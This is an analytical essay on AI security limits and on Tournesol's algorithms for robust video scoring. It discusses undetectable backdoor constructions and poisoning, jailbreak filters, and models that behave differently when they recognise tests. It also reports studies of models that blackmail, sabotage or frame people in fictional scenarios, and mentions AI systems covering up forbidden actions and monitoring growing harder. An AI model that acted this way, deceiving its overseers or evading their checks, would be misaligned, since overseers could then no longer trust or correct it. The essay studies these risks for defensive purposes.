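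This limit holds only if nobody chooses queries to cause a failure. If a backdoor's trigger is a string of ten random letters, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possible strings. A million random strings would have about one chance in 140 million of including the trigger, and a million ordinary queries would be even less likely to include it. The attacker, who knows the trigger, needs only one attempt. Random testing can therefore measure how often a model harms ordinary users by accident, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

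Testing also relies on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where this failed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal for that recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8%. These tests concerned the model's own conduct rather than poison or leaks. Still, if a model can tell tests from real use, a sample of a million test prompts puts no limit on its failures in real use.

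### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a theorem that rules out some kinds of testing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change to it. The company could sell this service to people who want a loan.

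The attacker in this theorem is the company that trains the model. Someone who merely contributes data does not have the same power.

One of their methods works on any model. It uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key.

1. The company adds a component that looks for a signature in the least important digits of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount.
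2. If the signature is valid, the component changes the decision. Otherwise the model answers as it did before.
3. To find any application on which the two versions differ, a tester would have to forge a signature.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures efficiently, and the security of software updates and many online payments relies on the same assumption. Under this assumption, even a tester who has seen some of the altered applications cannot produce a new one. But the method is guaranteed to fool only testers who see nothing beyond the model's answers. A tester who can examine the model itself might notice the extra component.

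Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has the complete model and its training data. The company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. The researchers proved this for two simple kinds of model. The first, random Fourier features, passes the input through randomly chosen waves, and training sets only the weight of each wave. The second is a network with a single hidden layer.

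Each proof assumes that a particular problem is hard, which experts believe but nobody has proved. For the first model, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, where the task is to detect a faint periodic pattern in random points in many dimensions. For the second, it is sparse principal component analysis, where the task is to find a direction that uses only a few coordinates and in which the data varies slightly more than in other directions. A fast algorithm for either problem could one day expose the corresponding backdoor.

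El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the theorem to warn that a technology company, or a government with influence over one, could secretly exempt its own material from content moderation. This is a reason to distrust a model's developer, but it does not show that a stranger could plant an equally well-hidden backdoor by posting web pages that poison the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that backdoors from poisoned data would probably be detectable.

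Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, later clarified the difference by studying attackers whose secret rule for recognizing triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. To plant the backdoor, the attacker needs the model to learn the rule from those labels, through ordinary training, well enough to recognize new triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and recognize triggers with the same error rates. So if a rule is too hard for a defender to learn from examples, a model cannot learn it from poisoned examples either.

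Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same form. The attack and the defender's reconstruction began to succeed together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when recovering the secret was a hard cryptographic problem.

A defender may still have trouble using this result. Learning the rule requires examples of triggers, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has none. Kaneko's theorem covers reconstructing the rule but not detecting a backdoor. It also leaves out attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret.

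### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user of a suspect model may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it is there. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested three ways to do this, each with a weakness.

- The company could prove that it carried out the training correctly. It would also have to prove that its random numbers were genuine, and the proof would take much more work than the training.
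- The bank could train the model a little further. The backdoor based on signatures survives this.
- The bank could add random noise to each application before the model sees it. This works only if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes are.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) bases another approach on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, such as 38, and has the program compute 27 + 38 = 65, 45 − 38 = 7 and 65 + 7 = 72. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

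The same idea defeats a backdoor because the user never asks the question whose answer the attacker has changed. In the earlier rent example, suppose the right answer is 3 per room, but a backdoor makes the model predict 78 for a flat with six rooms. The user can instead ask about ten rooms and four rooms, then subtract the answers to get 30 − 12 = 18. In the actual method, the user chooses the questions at random so that each looks like a typical input, for which an accurate model is usually right.

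The approach only works if the true answers follow a pattern that lets the user calculate one from others. The researchers proved that it works for answers close to a linear function, a polynomial or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. Nobody can calculate the right answer to a question about vaccines from the answers to two random questions, so the proofs do not extend to chatbots.

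### The case for layered defences

A developer can reply that people can be safe without a proof, as long as harm is rare and limited. Developers can measure how often harm happens and how bad it is, and reduce both over time. Even in cryptography, people rely on digital signatures that nobody has proved unforgeable, because experts have tried to forge them for decades and failed. A proved limit can also apply to the wrong thing. VaultGemma's, for example, protects sequences of text instead of people.

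Several imperfect defences can work well together. If three filters each miss 5% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only one attack in 8,000 gets past all of them. The company can also block accounts that keep trying and retrain a filter when somebody finds a weakness. A worst-case theorem doesn't account for the effort an attack takes, and a criminal may give up if finding one that works takes months.

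Anthropic has built such a system against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one for the user's prompt and one for the answer as the model writes it. The researchers wrote a description of the content the filters should allow or block, and had a language model produce training examples from it. In an automated test, the filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

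Anthropic also invited people to attack an early version of its filters. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got answers to most of the forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Anthropic then produced a lighter version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than an unprotected model, but needed 23.7% more computation.

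*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced these drawbacks. A filter that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. The filters also judge an answer together with the question, because an attacker can disguise a harmful answer to look harmless on its own. Another check uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works. The system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

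These results are better evidence than a random sample of queries, because the testers were trying to cause failures. They contradict the idea that measures without a guarantee achieve little. But the one-in-8,000 figure for three filters assumes that they fail independently. If one way of disguising a request fools all three, an attacker's chance of success is at least 5%. Even at one in 8,000, an attacker who can make 10,000 independent attempts has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

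*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some language models, no filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it reads only the prompt and runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes the existence of *time-lock puzzles*, which take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The proof uses a specially constructed model, so it doesn't show that filters fail on ordinary ones. It also doesn't rule out slower filters or filters that read the model's activations, like the one in the newer Anthropic system.

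The filters also have a practical limit against poisoning, because they detect subjects that a developer can describe in advance, such as instructions for making a weapon. A slightly biased answer about a politician or a false claim on an obscure subject doesn't fit any such category. Measured risk is therefore a strong argument against some of the dangers that El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss, but a weak one against propaganda, their main example.

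### How far fine-tuning carries over

Recent experiments at Anthropic tested the objection that a fine-tuned model may fail in unexpected settings. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, into fictional situations where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The EPFL definition of safety does not cover a model's own misconduct, but the experiments show how well training examples prepare a model for other cases. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across the three situations.

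| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, with responses that avoid the misconduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with responses that also discuss the ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

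The first method hardly worked, even though every example showed the model behaving well in a situation much like the test. The advice to users resembled the test least, but it worked as well as the best alternative with less than a twentieth of the text. It also produced the best results in a broader audit of the model's behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

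Kutasov and colleagues also found support for the EPFL researchers' suspicion. Training on situations like those in the test reduced misconduct in the test but not in separate audits. They warn that such training makes a test less able to detect misconduct without making the model much better in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training examples.

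AI systems can now do some of this repair work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced each fault, including on a test that the agents had not used and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This makes repairs easier to make and to transfer to other models than El-Mhamdi and colleagues expected, but only for faults that somebody has already found and can measure.

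Anthropic's own researchers do not consider the problem solved. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Monitoring has also become harder because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning.

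Lindsey's statement is compatible with the results in the table. Some training carries over well, but so far researchers have had to find out which kind by trying it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic takes a similarly mixed view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he writes that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that future ones remain a serious worry. The seventh premise is therefore still true of fine-tuning, but the lack of a guarantee does not mean that fine-tuning has little effect.

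### The three calls

El-Mhamdi and colleagues end with demands on three groups. They want regulators to presume that a large AI model breaks the law, for example on data protection or discrimination, until its developer shows otherwise. They also want independent, well-funded agencies to certify each model before a company may sell it. They ask scientists and journalists to examine safety claims more rigorously, to watch for conflicts of interest, and to give security research more weight in reviews, hiring and grants. They ask developers for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and commercialization of large models, and of any other model with many parameters whose training data comes mostly from diverse users.

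The call for rigour needs no impossibility theorem, since claims of privacy are easy to misunderstand even when they are true.

Hardly any product comes with a proof that it is safe, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't justify the moratorium unless the harm would probably be severe and impossible to correct in time. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that even if only 1% of YouTube's billions of daily recommendations concern vaccines, the climate or mental health, there are tens of millions of "potentially life-endangering" recommendations a day. But that figure includes accurate recommendations, so it shows how many people an error could reach without measuring how many errors there are.

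The researchers' better argument is that large models concentrate risk. A doctor who believes a false claim can harm their own patients, but a popular model can give the same false answer to millions of people at once. Slower deployment would leave time to discover such errors while fewer people use the model. However, this supports releasing models in stages as much as it supports a moratorium. The researchers also do not compare the harm with the benefits people would lose, and the theorems cannot determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for security.

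Certification creates a difficulty for the researchers' own position. If it requires a proved limit on poisoning and leaks, their thesis implies that no highly accurate large model could pass, which would amount to a permanent ban on such models. If it accepts test results that show a low risk, then some of the "alchemical" fixes may be good enough. The researchers do not say which standard the agencies should use.

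The theorem on undetectable backdoors implies that an agency that examines only a finished model cannot rule out every backdoor, however many tests it runs. It would have to supervise the training, including the choice of random numbers, or trust the developer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer a third option, in which many parties train the model together in a way that each can verify.

### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

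The researchers point out that other mature industries, such as aircraft and pharmaceuticals, already have to show that their products comply. This supports their view of who should carry the burden of proof. A manufacturer may not sell a new airliner or medicine until a regulator approves it, and the public doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

The comparison with medicines helps the EPFL researchers' critics on what counts as proof. Regulators approve medicines based on trials, which can show that a side effect is rare but not that it never happens. That may be acceptable for a drug that saves lives. Doctors continue to report side effects after approval, so medicines, like chatbots, are partly tested on the public.

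Aircraft engineers rely more on theory. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying, which is far too long to test. Engineers calculate this rate from the measurable failure rates of individual parts and the way backup systems work together. Nobody knows how to divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. This supports the complaint that AI developers lack a theory of how their products fail, although aircraft makers have no proof against every possible accident either.

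The comparisons with medicines and aircraft leave out intelligent opponents. Side effects and metal fatigue aren't deliberate, but someone who poisons training data can study a developer's tests and prepare an attack that passes them. Statistics from ordinary use are therefore weaker evidence of a model's security than of a medicine's safety. Airlines also face saboteurs, however, and they rely on layered defences such as guards, searches and locked cockpit doors, without asking manufacturers to prove that an aircraft can withstand any attack.

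On balance, the comparison supports requiring approval before sale, with the developer supplying the evidence. It does not support requiring mathematical guarantees, and it supports a moratorium only on models whose developers cannot produce any convincing evidence.

### How far European law has moved

European data protection law comes close to the presumption the researchers want. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organization that handles personal data must be able to demonstrate that it complies. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, applied this requirement to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. A developer cannot simply declare that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so outside the regulation, because the authorities have to examine each case.

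A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data from it and that it would reveal such data in response to a query, whether or not the user intended this. The assessment must consider all means anyone is reasonably likely to use. If a developer's documents do not show that it took effective measures, an authority may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

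This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues asked, but does not require a guarantee. "Insignificant" is a matter of degree, and a developer can support its case with tests against known attacks as well as differential privacy. A model that isn't anonymous may also be lawful if the developer has a valid legal basis for using the data.

The EU's AI Act mentions poisoning by name. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data and attacks on confidentiality. For most of these systems, the developer assesses its own compliance, without an independent agency of the kind the EPFL researchers propose.

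These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed most of them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). A second group of high-risk systems has until August 2028, though the duties themselves have not changed (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The European Parliament also expects the law to take full effect in 2028 (*AI Act*, 2025, a timeline updated in October 2026).

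Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. The European Commission can already enforce these rules, but a company does not need permission to release such a model, and the Act contains no moratorium.

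Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment has only bought time. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would have a different reason to object to the delay, since it lets companies keep deploying high-risk systems without meeting the Act's requirements on poisoning.

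## How Tournesol turns untrusted judgments into scores

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Rouault were already working on a remedy before the paper on large AI models came out. In the 2021 white paper *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues argue that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". Because robust training methods have limits, they conclude that safe algorithms first need a large, secure collection of human judgments. They hope developers will later use this collection for recommendation systems, content moderation and language models.

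Like a developer who trains on web text, a public platform such as Tournesol cannot choose its contributors' opinions. But Tournesol's task is easier because its contributors submit numbers in a fixed range about particular videos, and its software can limit how much each person changes a result.

### What contributors do

A contributor picks two YouTube videos and places a slider between −10 (the left one is much better) and 10 (the right one is much better). The main question is which video Tournesol should recommend more widely. Nine optional questions cover qualities such as reliability, clarity and importance.

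The white paper gives two reasons for using comparisons instead of star ratings. People tend to overuse the ends of a rating scale, and a demanding audience can rate a good mathematics video lower than an easy-going audience rates a mediocre video on another subject. Comparisons reduce these problems but do not remove them. For example, of two early contributors who rated similar videos, one kept the slider near the middle while the other often pushed it towards the ends.

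The program that processes the comparisons has changed several times. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022), whose latest version dates from September 2024, divides the work into six steps. An August 2023 version of the same preprint, then titled *Tournesol*, grouped it into four.

| | 2021 | August 2023 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0 to 100 | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 |
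| Who affects the public scores | Verified accounts | Everyone, with more weight for trusted accounts | Same as 2023 |
| Personal scores | Bradley-Terry model | Generalized Bradley-Terry model | Same as 2023 |
| Correction for strict and generous raters | None | Adapted Mehestan | Adapted Mehestan |
| Public score | Close to a median | Regularized median | Regularized 20% quantile |

To see how the current version works, suppose that Alice has an email address at EPFL, Bob has one at the World Health Organization, and Carol uses Gmail. All three are honest. Mallory also uses Gmail, runs 95 fake accounts, and wants Tournesol to recommend a video about a false cancer cure.

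### Trust from email addresses and vouching

Creating many accounts to gain influence is called a *Sybil attack*. The ideal defence would be to check that every account belongs to a different person, but nobody can do this reliably on a large scale. Tournesol's managers instead keep a list of email domains where an outsider would struggle to create many addresses. A contributor with a verified address at one of these domains, such as epfl.ch or who.int, starts with a *pretrust* of 0.8, while a Gmail user starts with zero.

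Most people have no address at a listed domain, so contributors can also vouch that somebody is a real person with only one active account. An algorithm named LipschiTrust turns pretrust and vouches into trust scores. It repeats this update for every user u until the scores settle:

trust of u = the smaller of 1 and [pretrust of u + 0.8 × the sum of (trust of v)/(5 + kᵥ)]

The sum covers everyone who vouched for u, and kᵥ is the number of people v has vouched for. The main text of the 2024 paper sets pretrust to 1, but its list of experimental settings and Tournesol's software documentation give 0.8.

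The 5 represents an imaginary recipient, the *sink*, which counts as five vouchees. Without it, a person's second vouch would halve the value of their first, so people would hesitate to vouch. With it, the first vouchee's share only falls from 1/6 to 1/7.

Suppose Alice and Bob have each vouched for three people. Both vouched for Carol, and Bob also vouched for Mallory, who tricked him into it. The other people they vouched for don't rate the video. Mallory vouches for all 95 fake accounts.

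| Account | Calculation | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bob | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Carol | 0.8 × (0.8/8 + 0.8/8) | 0.16 |
| Mallory | 0.8 × 0.8/8 | 0.08 |
| Each fake account | 0.8 × 0.08/100 | 0.00064 |

The 95 fake accounts have a total trust of 0.061, less than Mallory's own 0.08. Mallory could gain a little more by having the fake accounts vouch for further fake accounts, but each generation receives at most 0.8 times the trust of the one before. The total gain is therefore at most 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4 times Mallory's trust, or 0.32.

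Hoang and colleagues prove that in any network of vouches, including circular ones, one person's vouches can change everyone's trust scores by a total of at most 4 times that person's own score. Since no trust score can exceed 1, no contributor's vouches can change the scores by more than 4 in total. EigenTrust, the older algorithm on which LipschiTrust builds, has no such cap, so an account with many vouches can become very powerful.

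The theorem takes pretrust as given. If an attacker takes over the mail server of a listed domain and creates 1,000 addresses, each one starts with a trust of 0.8 and needs no vouch. The white paper mentions this danger.

### Voting rights for each video

If trust alone determined voting rights, a newcomer with a Gmail address and no vouches would have no influence. Tournesol's users asked for untrusted people to count too, so the program adds a limited amount of extra voting rights for each video.

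1. Add up the trust of everyone who rated the video: 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.061 = 1.90.
2. Calculate the allowance for extra voting rights, which is 2 plus a tenth of that total, or 2.19.
3. Find the minimum voting right that uses up the allowance. Raising each of the 95 fake accounts from 0.00064 to 0.0237 takes 2.19.
4. Give each account its trust or the minimum, whichever is higher. The minimum can't exceed 1.

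Someone who rates a video privately receives half the usual voting right, because outsiders cannot check private ratings.

The honest contributors have voting rights of 1.76 in total, and Mallory's accounts have 2.33, or 57% of all voting rights. If voting rights depended on trust alone, Mallory would have 7%. The rule that includes newcomers gives the attacker a majority here because so few trusted people rated the video. If 100 people with Alice's level of trust had rated it, Mallory's share would be about 11%.

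Creating more accounts hardly helps Mallory, since they all share one allowance. With 9,500 fake accounts instead of 95, Mallory's voting rights would rise only from 2.331 to 2.334. But the fake accounts do reduce honest people's voting rights. If only Alice, Bob and Carol had rated the video, the allowance would have been large enough to give each a full vote of 1. The attack reduces Carol's vote to 0.16.

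### From comparisons to personal scores

The program next computes each contributor's personal score for every video they have compared. It uses a generalized version of the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method that estimates competitors' strength from their wins and losses. Chess ratings use a similar idea.

The original model handles only wins and losses, while Tournesol's slider also records how strong a preference is. The 2021 program fed slider positions into the old formula, so placing the slider exactly in the middle had no effect on the scores, even though it meant that the contributor found the two videos equally good.

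Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) solve this in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. A developer first states how people would rate two equally good videos. Tournesol assumes that every slider position is then equally likely. If the left video's score is higher by t, the probability of a position r is proportional to e^(−rt/10), so positions that favour the left video become more likely. The program then chooses the scores that minimize

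0.01 × (sum of the squared scores) + sum over all comparisons of [ln(sinh(t)/t) + rt/10]

The squared scores keep the results from becoming extreme when there is little data. The logarithm is smallest when t is zero, so a slider in the middle now pulls the two scores together.

Suppose a contributor has made only one comparison. Setting the derivative to zero gives

coth(t) − 1/t + 0.01t = −r/10

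A preference of 1 point for the left video puts the scores 0.29 apart, a preference of 5 points puts them 1.7 apart, and the maximum of 10 puts them 10 apart. If each fake account gives Mallory's video the maximum preference over some other video, each account's personal scores are 5 for Mallory's video and −5 for the other.

Fageot and colleagues prove three properties of such models. First, there is exactly one best set of scores, and a computer can find it quickly. Second, rating a video more favourably in a comparison can never lower its score. Third, if slider positions have a fixed range, one new comparison can change the scores only by a limited amount, which matters on a website where people often click by mistake. These properties don't stop a dishonest contributor from giving any video a high personal score, so protection against such people has to come from the later steps.

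The program also estimates how uncertain each score is by finding how far the score must move up or down before the contributor's comparisons become e (about 2.7) times less likely. A score based on a single comparison is usually more uncertain than one based on ten, so it has less effect on the public score.

These models infer a contributor's scores only for the videos that contributor has compared. This limits the damage from fake accounts, which can vote only on the videos they compare, but it also leaves most videos with few votes. A model that guesses the missing scores can lower a video's score after somebody prefers it to another. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) identifies conditions under which a model can guess scores without this fault. Hoang and colleagues also left open how to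 include direct ratings such as likes. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) addresses how to combine comparisons and ratings.

### Putting strict and generous raters on one scale

Personal scores from different people are not directly comparable, especially when each person chooses which videos to rate. Suppose four videos have true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Bob is generous, spreads his scores widely and skips the best video. Alice is strict and skips the worst one.

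| Video | True quality | Bob's score | Alice's score | Plain average | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | – | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 6 | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | – | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |

The plain average puts the best video last, because only the strict rater scored it. Mehestan, an algorithm by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) in *Robust Sparse Voting*, corrects this by using the videos that both people rated. Without its security features, it would work like this:

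1. Bob's scores for B and C are 2 apart and Alice's are 1 apart. To match Alice, Bob would have to multiply his scores by 0.5, and to match himself, by 1. The average is 0.75. For Alice, the average of 2 and 1 is 1.5. Both gaps are now 1.5.
2. Bob's scores for B and C are now 4.5 and 6, and Alice's are −1.5 and 0. Bob is 6 points higher on both, so he moves down by 3 and Alice moves up by 3.

The scaled scores are evenly spaced and in the right order, and the two raters agree on B and C. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method can guarantee this by adjusting each person's scores separately, for example by stretching them to run from 0 to 1. A method has to compare different people's scores with each other.

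Those comparisons give attackers an opening, since a malicious rater could distort other people's scales. Mehestan therefore replaces the plain averages with a rule that limits each person's influence. The researchers prove that removing one voter changes each final score by at most a chosen number, L. They call this *Lipschitz resilience*. They also prove that Mehestan recovers the correct scores if everyone agrees on the true qualities, every two voters have scored at least one pair of the same videos differently, and every video has at least

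(8/L) × (largest gap in quality / smallest gap in quality)²

voters. With L = 0.1 and the four videos above, that is 80 × 3², or 720 voters per video. Tournesol is far from this number, since its 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos in the 2024 paper amount to about 11 comparisons per video. A larger L would need fewer voters but give each attacker more influence. The researchers don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off.

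The unanimity condition is also strict. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient method can always recover the view of a mere majority. In their simulations with 150 voters, Mehestan recovered the true scores well when voters had rated enough of the 300 options. With very few ratings, it did worse than a simple method that rescaled each voter's scores to the same range and took the median.

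Tournesol uses a modified version, because many of its contributors rate few videos and the original is too slow. The program selects up to 100 of the most active contributors with a trust score of at least 0.1, puts their scores on a common scale and adjusts everyone else's to match. Mallory's trust of 0.08 is too low for this group, but another vouch like Bob's would raise it enough. In the 2023 version, Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured accuracy over security in this step.

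Contributors mostly rate videos they like, so an average rated video is probably better than a random one on YouTube. The program therefore shifts the scores so that about 15% of them lie below zero, the default score for an unrated video. It then divides all scores by a measure of their spread, chosen so that about 90% of them fall within a normal range.

### Combining the scores

The public score is easiest to understand as a balance of forces. In the 2023 version, each contributor pulled the public score m towards their own score with a strength equal to their voting right, however far away it was. A spring pulled m back towards zero with a strength of m/L, where L is 0.1. In mathematical terms, the program minimized

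m²/(2L) + sum over contributors of (voting right × distance from m to their score)

Without the spring, the result would be the weighted median. Allouah and colleagues show that neither the median nor the average is Lipschitz-resilient. If Mallory is the only person to rate a video, both rules return whatever score Mallory chooses. With the spring, a single person with a full vote can move the score from zero to at most 0.1.

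In the 2024 version, an upward pull has only a quarter of the strength of a downward pull. Without the spring, the result would then be the value with 20% of the voting rights below it and 80% above. This favours videos that nearly everyone likes over videos that half the contributors love and the other half hate. (The formula printed in the paper has the two strengths the wrong way round, which would give the 80% quantile and defeat this purpose.)

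For display, the program turns each public score m into a number between −100 and 100 with the formula 100m/√(1 + m²). A score of 0.1 becomes 10, a score of 1 becomes 71, and a score of 5 becomes 98. Tournesol does not recommend videos that score below 20 on this scale.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol give the cancer video a personal score of −1 after scaling, and all 96 of Mallory's accounts give it 5. Ignoring uncertainty, the 2023 rule balances when m/0.1 = 2.33 − 1.76, so m is 0.057. The 2024 rule cuts Mallory's pull to 2.33/4 = 0.58, so m is 0.1 × (0.58 − 1.76) = −0.12.

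| Rule | Displayed score without the attack | Displayed score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all accounts | −71 | 98 |
| 2023 rule (median with a spring) | −29 | 6 |
| 2024 rule (20% quantile with a spring) | −29 | −12 |

The plain average would rank the false-cure video among the best on the site. Both Tournesol rules keep it below the threshold, although Mallory has most of the voting rights. The 2023 rule would fail if no honest person rated the video, because Mallory's accounts would have voting rights of 2.15, enough for a displayed score of 21. Under the 2024 rule, the score would be only 5.

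The stronger downward pull also makes it harder for good videos to reach the threshold of 20. Hoang and colleagues calculate that a video needs at least three contributors to reach it, but they count upward pulls at full strength. At a quarter of that strength, a video needs at least nine fully trusted contributors, even if they all agree. An attacker can also use the rule to suppress a video. If the three honest contributors gave a good video a 1 and Mallory's accounts gave it −5, its displayed score would fall from 7 to −19.

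When the researchers tried different quantiles on 484 heavily rated videos, the videos that dropped furthest in the ranking were political or about divisive subjects such as eating meat. A low quantile therefore gives minorities something like a veto, whether or not they are sincere.

### Whether exaggeration pays

Even without fake accounts, a contributor could exaggerate their views to move the result closer to what they want. A voting rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preference.

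The median of single numbers passes this test, but an ordinary average doesn't. Suppose five people want scores of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, so the median is 3. If the person who wants 8 reports 100, the median stays at 3. If they report a number below 3, the median falls, moving further from 8. Tournesol's spring doesn't affect this argument, because someone who wants a higher score already pulls upwards with full strength.

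In several dimensions, the natural counterpart is the geometric median, which also serves as a defence in training. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes its principle as "one voter, one vote with a unit force", but shows that it is not strategyproof, meaning that a voter can gain by lying. In one example with three voters, a voter who is honest ends up almost 15% further from their goal than they would with the best lie. The researchers prove that in other cases the ratio between these two distances can be arbitrarily large.

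They also prove a more reassuring result for large groups. If many voters' preferences come independently from one smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, there is very likely a fixed limit on how much a voter can gain by lying. The limit depends on how unevenly the total distance to the voters curves around the median. A voter gains almost nothing by lying if it curves equally in all directions. If it curves four times as strongly in one direction as in another, the limit is between 25% and 300%. Strong polarization along one line produces this unevenness. Voters who exaggerate along that line then gain the most from lying, and if many do so, the votes become even more polarized.

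Tournesol avoids this problem in its last step by combining one number at a time, separately for each video and question. But this does not make the whole system strategyproof. A contributor with an uncertain score pulls the public score with less than full strength when it is close to their own. The pull has 71% of its full strength when the distance between the two scores equals the uncertainty, and over 99% when the distance is ten times the uncertainty, so a contributor can gain influence by exaggerating. Contributors' comparisons also affect several videos at once and help to set other people's scales. The white paper acknowledged that an existing strategyproofness theorem did not quite fit the 2021 system either.

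### Guarantees for parts and for the whole

For the last step, Hoang and colleagues prove that if the personal scores stay the same, the public score changes by at most L times the total change in voting rights. The attack on the cancer video reached this limit under the 2023 rule. It reduced Alice's and Bob's voting rights by 0.2 each and Carol's by 0.84, and it added 2.33 for Mallory's accounts. The total change was 3.57, so with L = 0.1 the score could move by at most 0.357, and it moved by exactly that much, from −0.3 to 0.057.

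The theorem does not limit what the attacker can do in the earlier steps. Mallory's accounts could also shift the scales on which Alice's and Bob's scores are measured, and the original proof for Mehestan no longer applies to Tournesol's version. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no security guarantee for the whole pipeline, and list this as an open problem.

Instead of such a proof, they offer simulations with 30 users and 50 items, in which dishonest users rated everything the opposite way from the typical honest user. A small L made the scores more resistant to dishonest users, while a larger L made them more accurate when most users were honest. The simulated attackers were fairly simple, and every user with a trusted email address was assumed to be honest, so the simulations did not test what happens when an attacker gains control of trusted addresses.

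## What Tournesol has achieved and whether it escapes the same limits

Tournesol estimates a few scores per video instead of a trillion parameters, so the theorems about large models should limit it less. But its scores are useful only if enough people rate each video, and participation has been modest.

### Size and present activity

Hoang and colleagues have published two sets of totals, each rounded down.

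| | August 2023 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 137,000 | 190,000 |
| Videos | 27,000 | 35,000 |
| People | 7,000 contributors | 10,000 active users |

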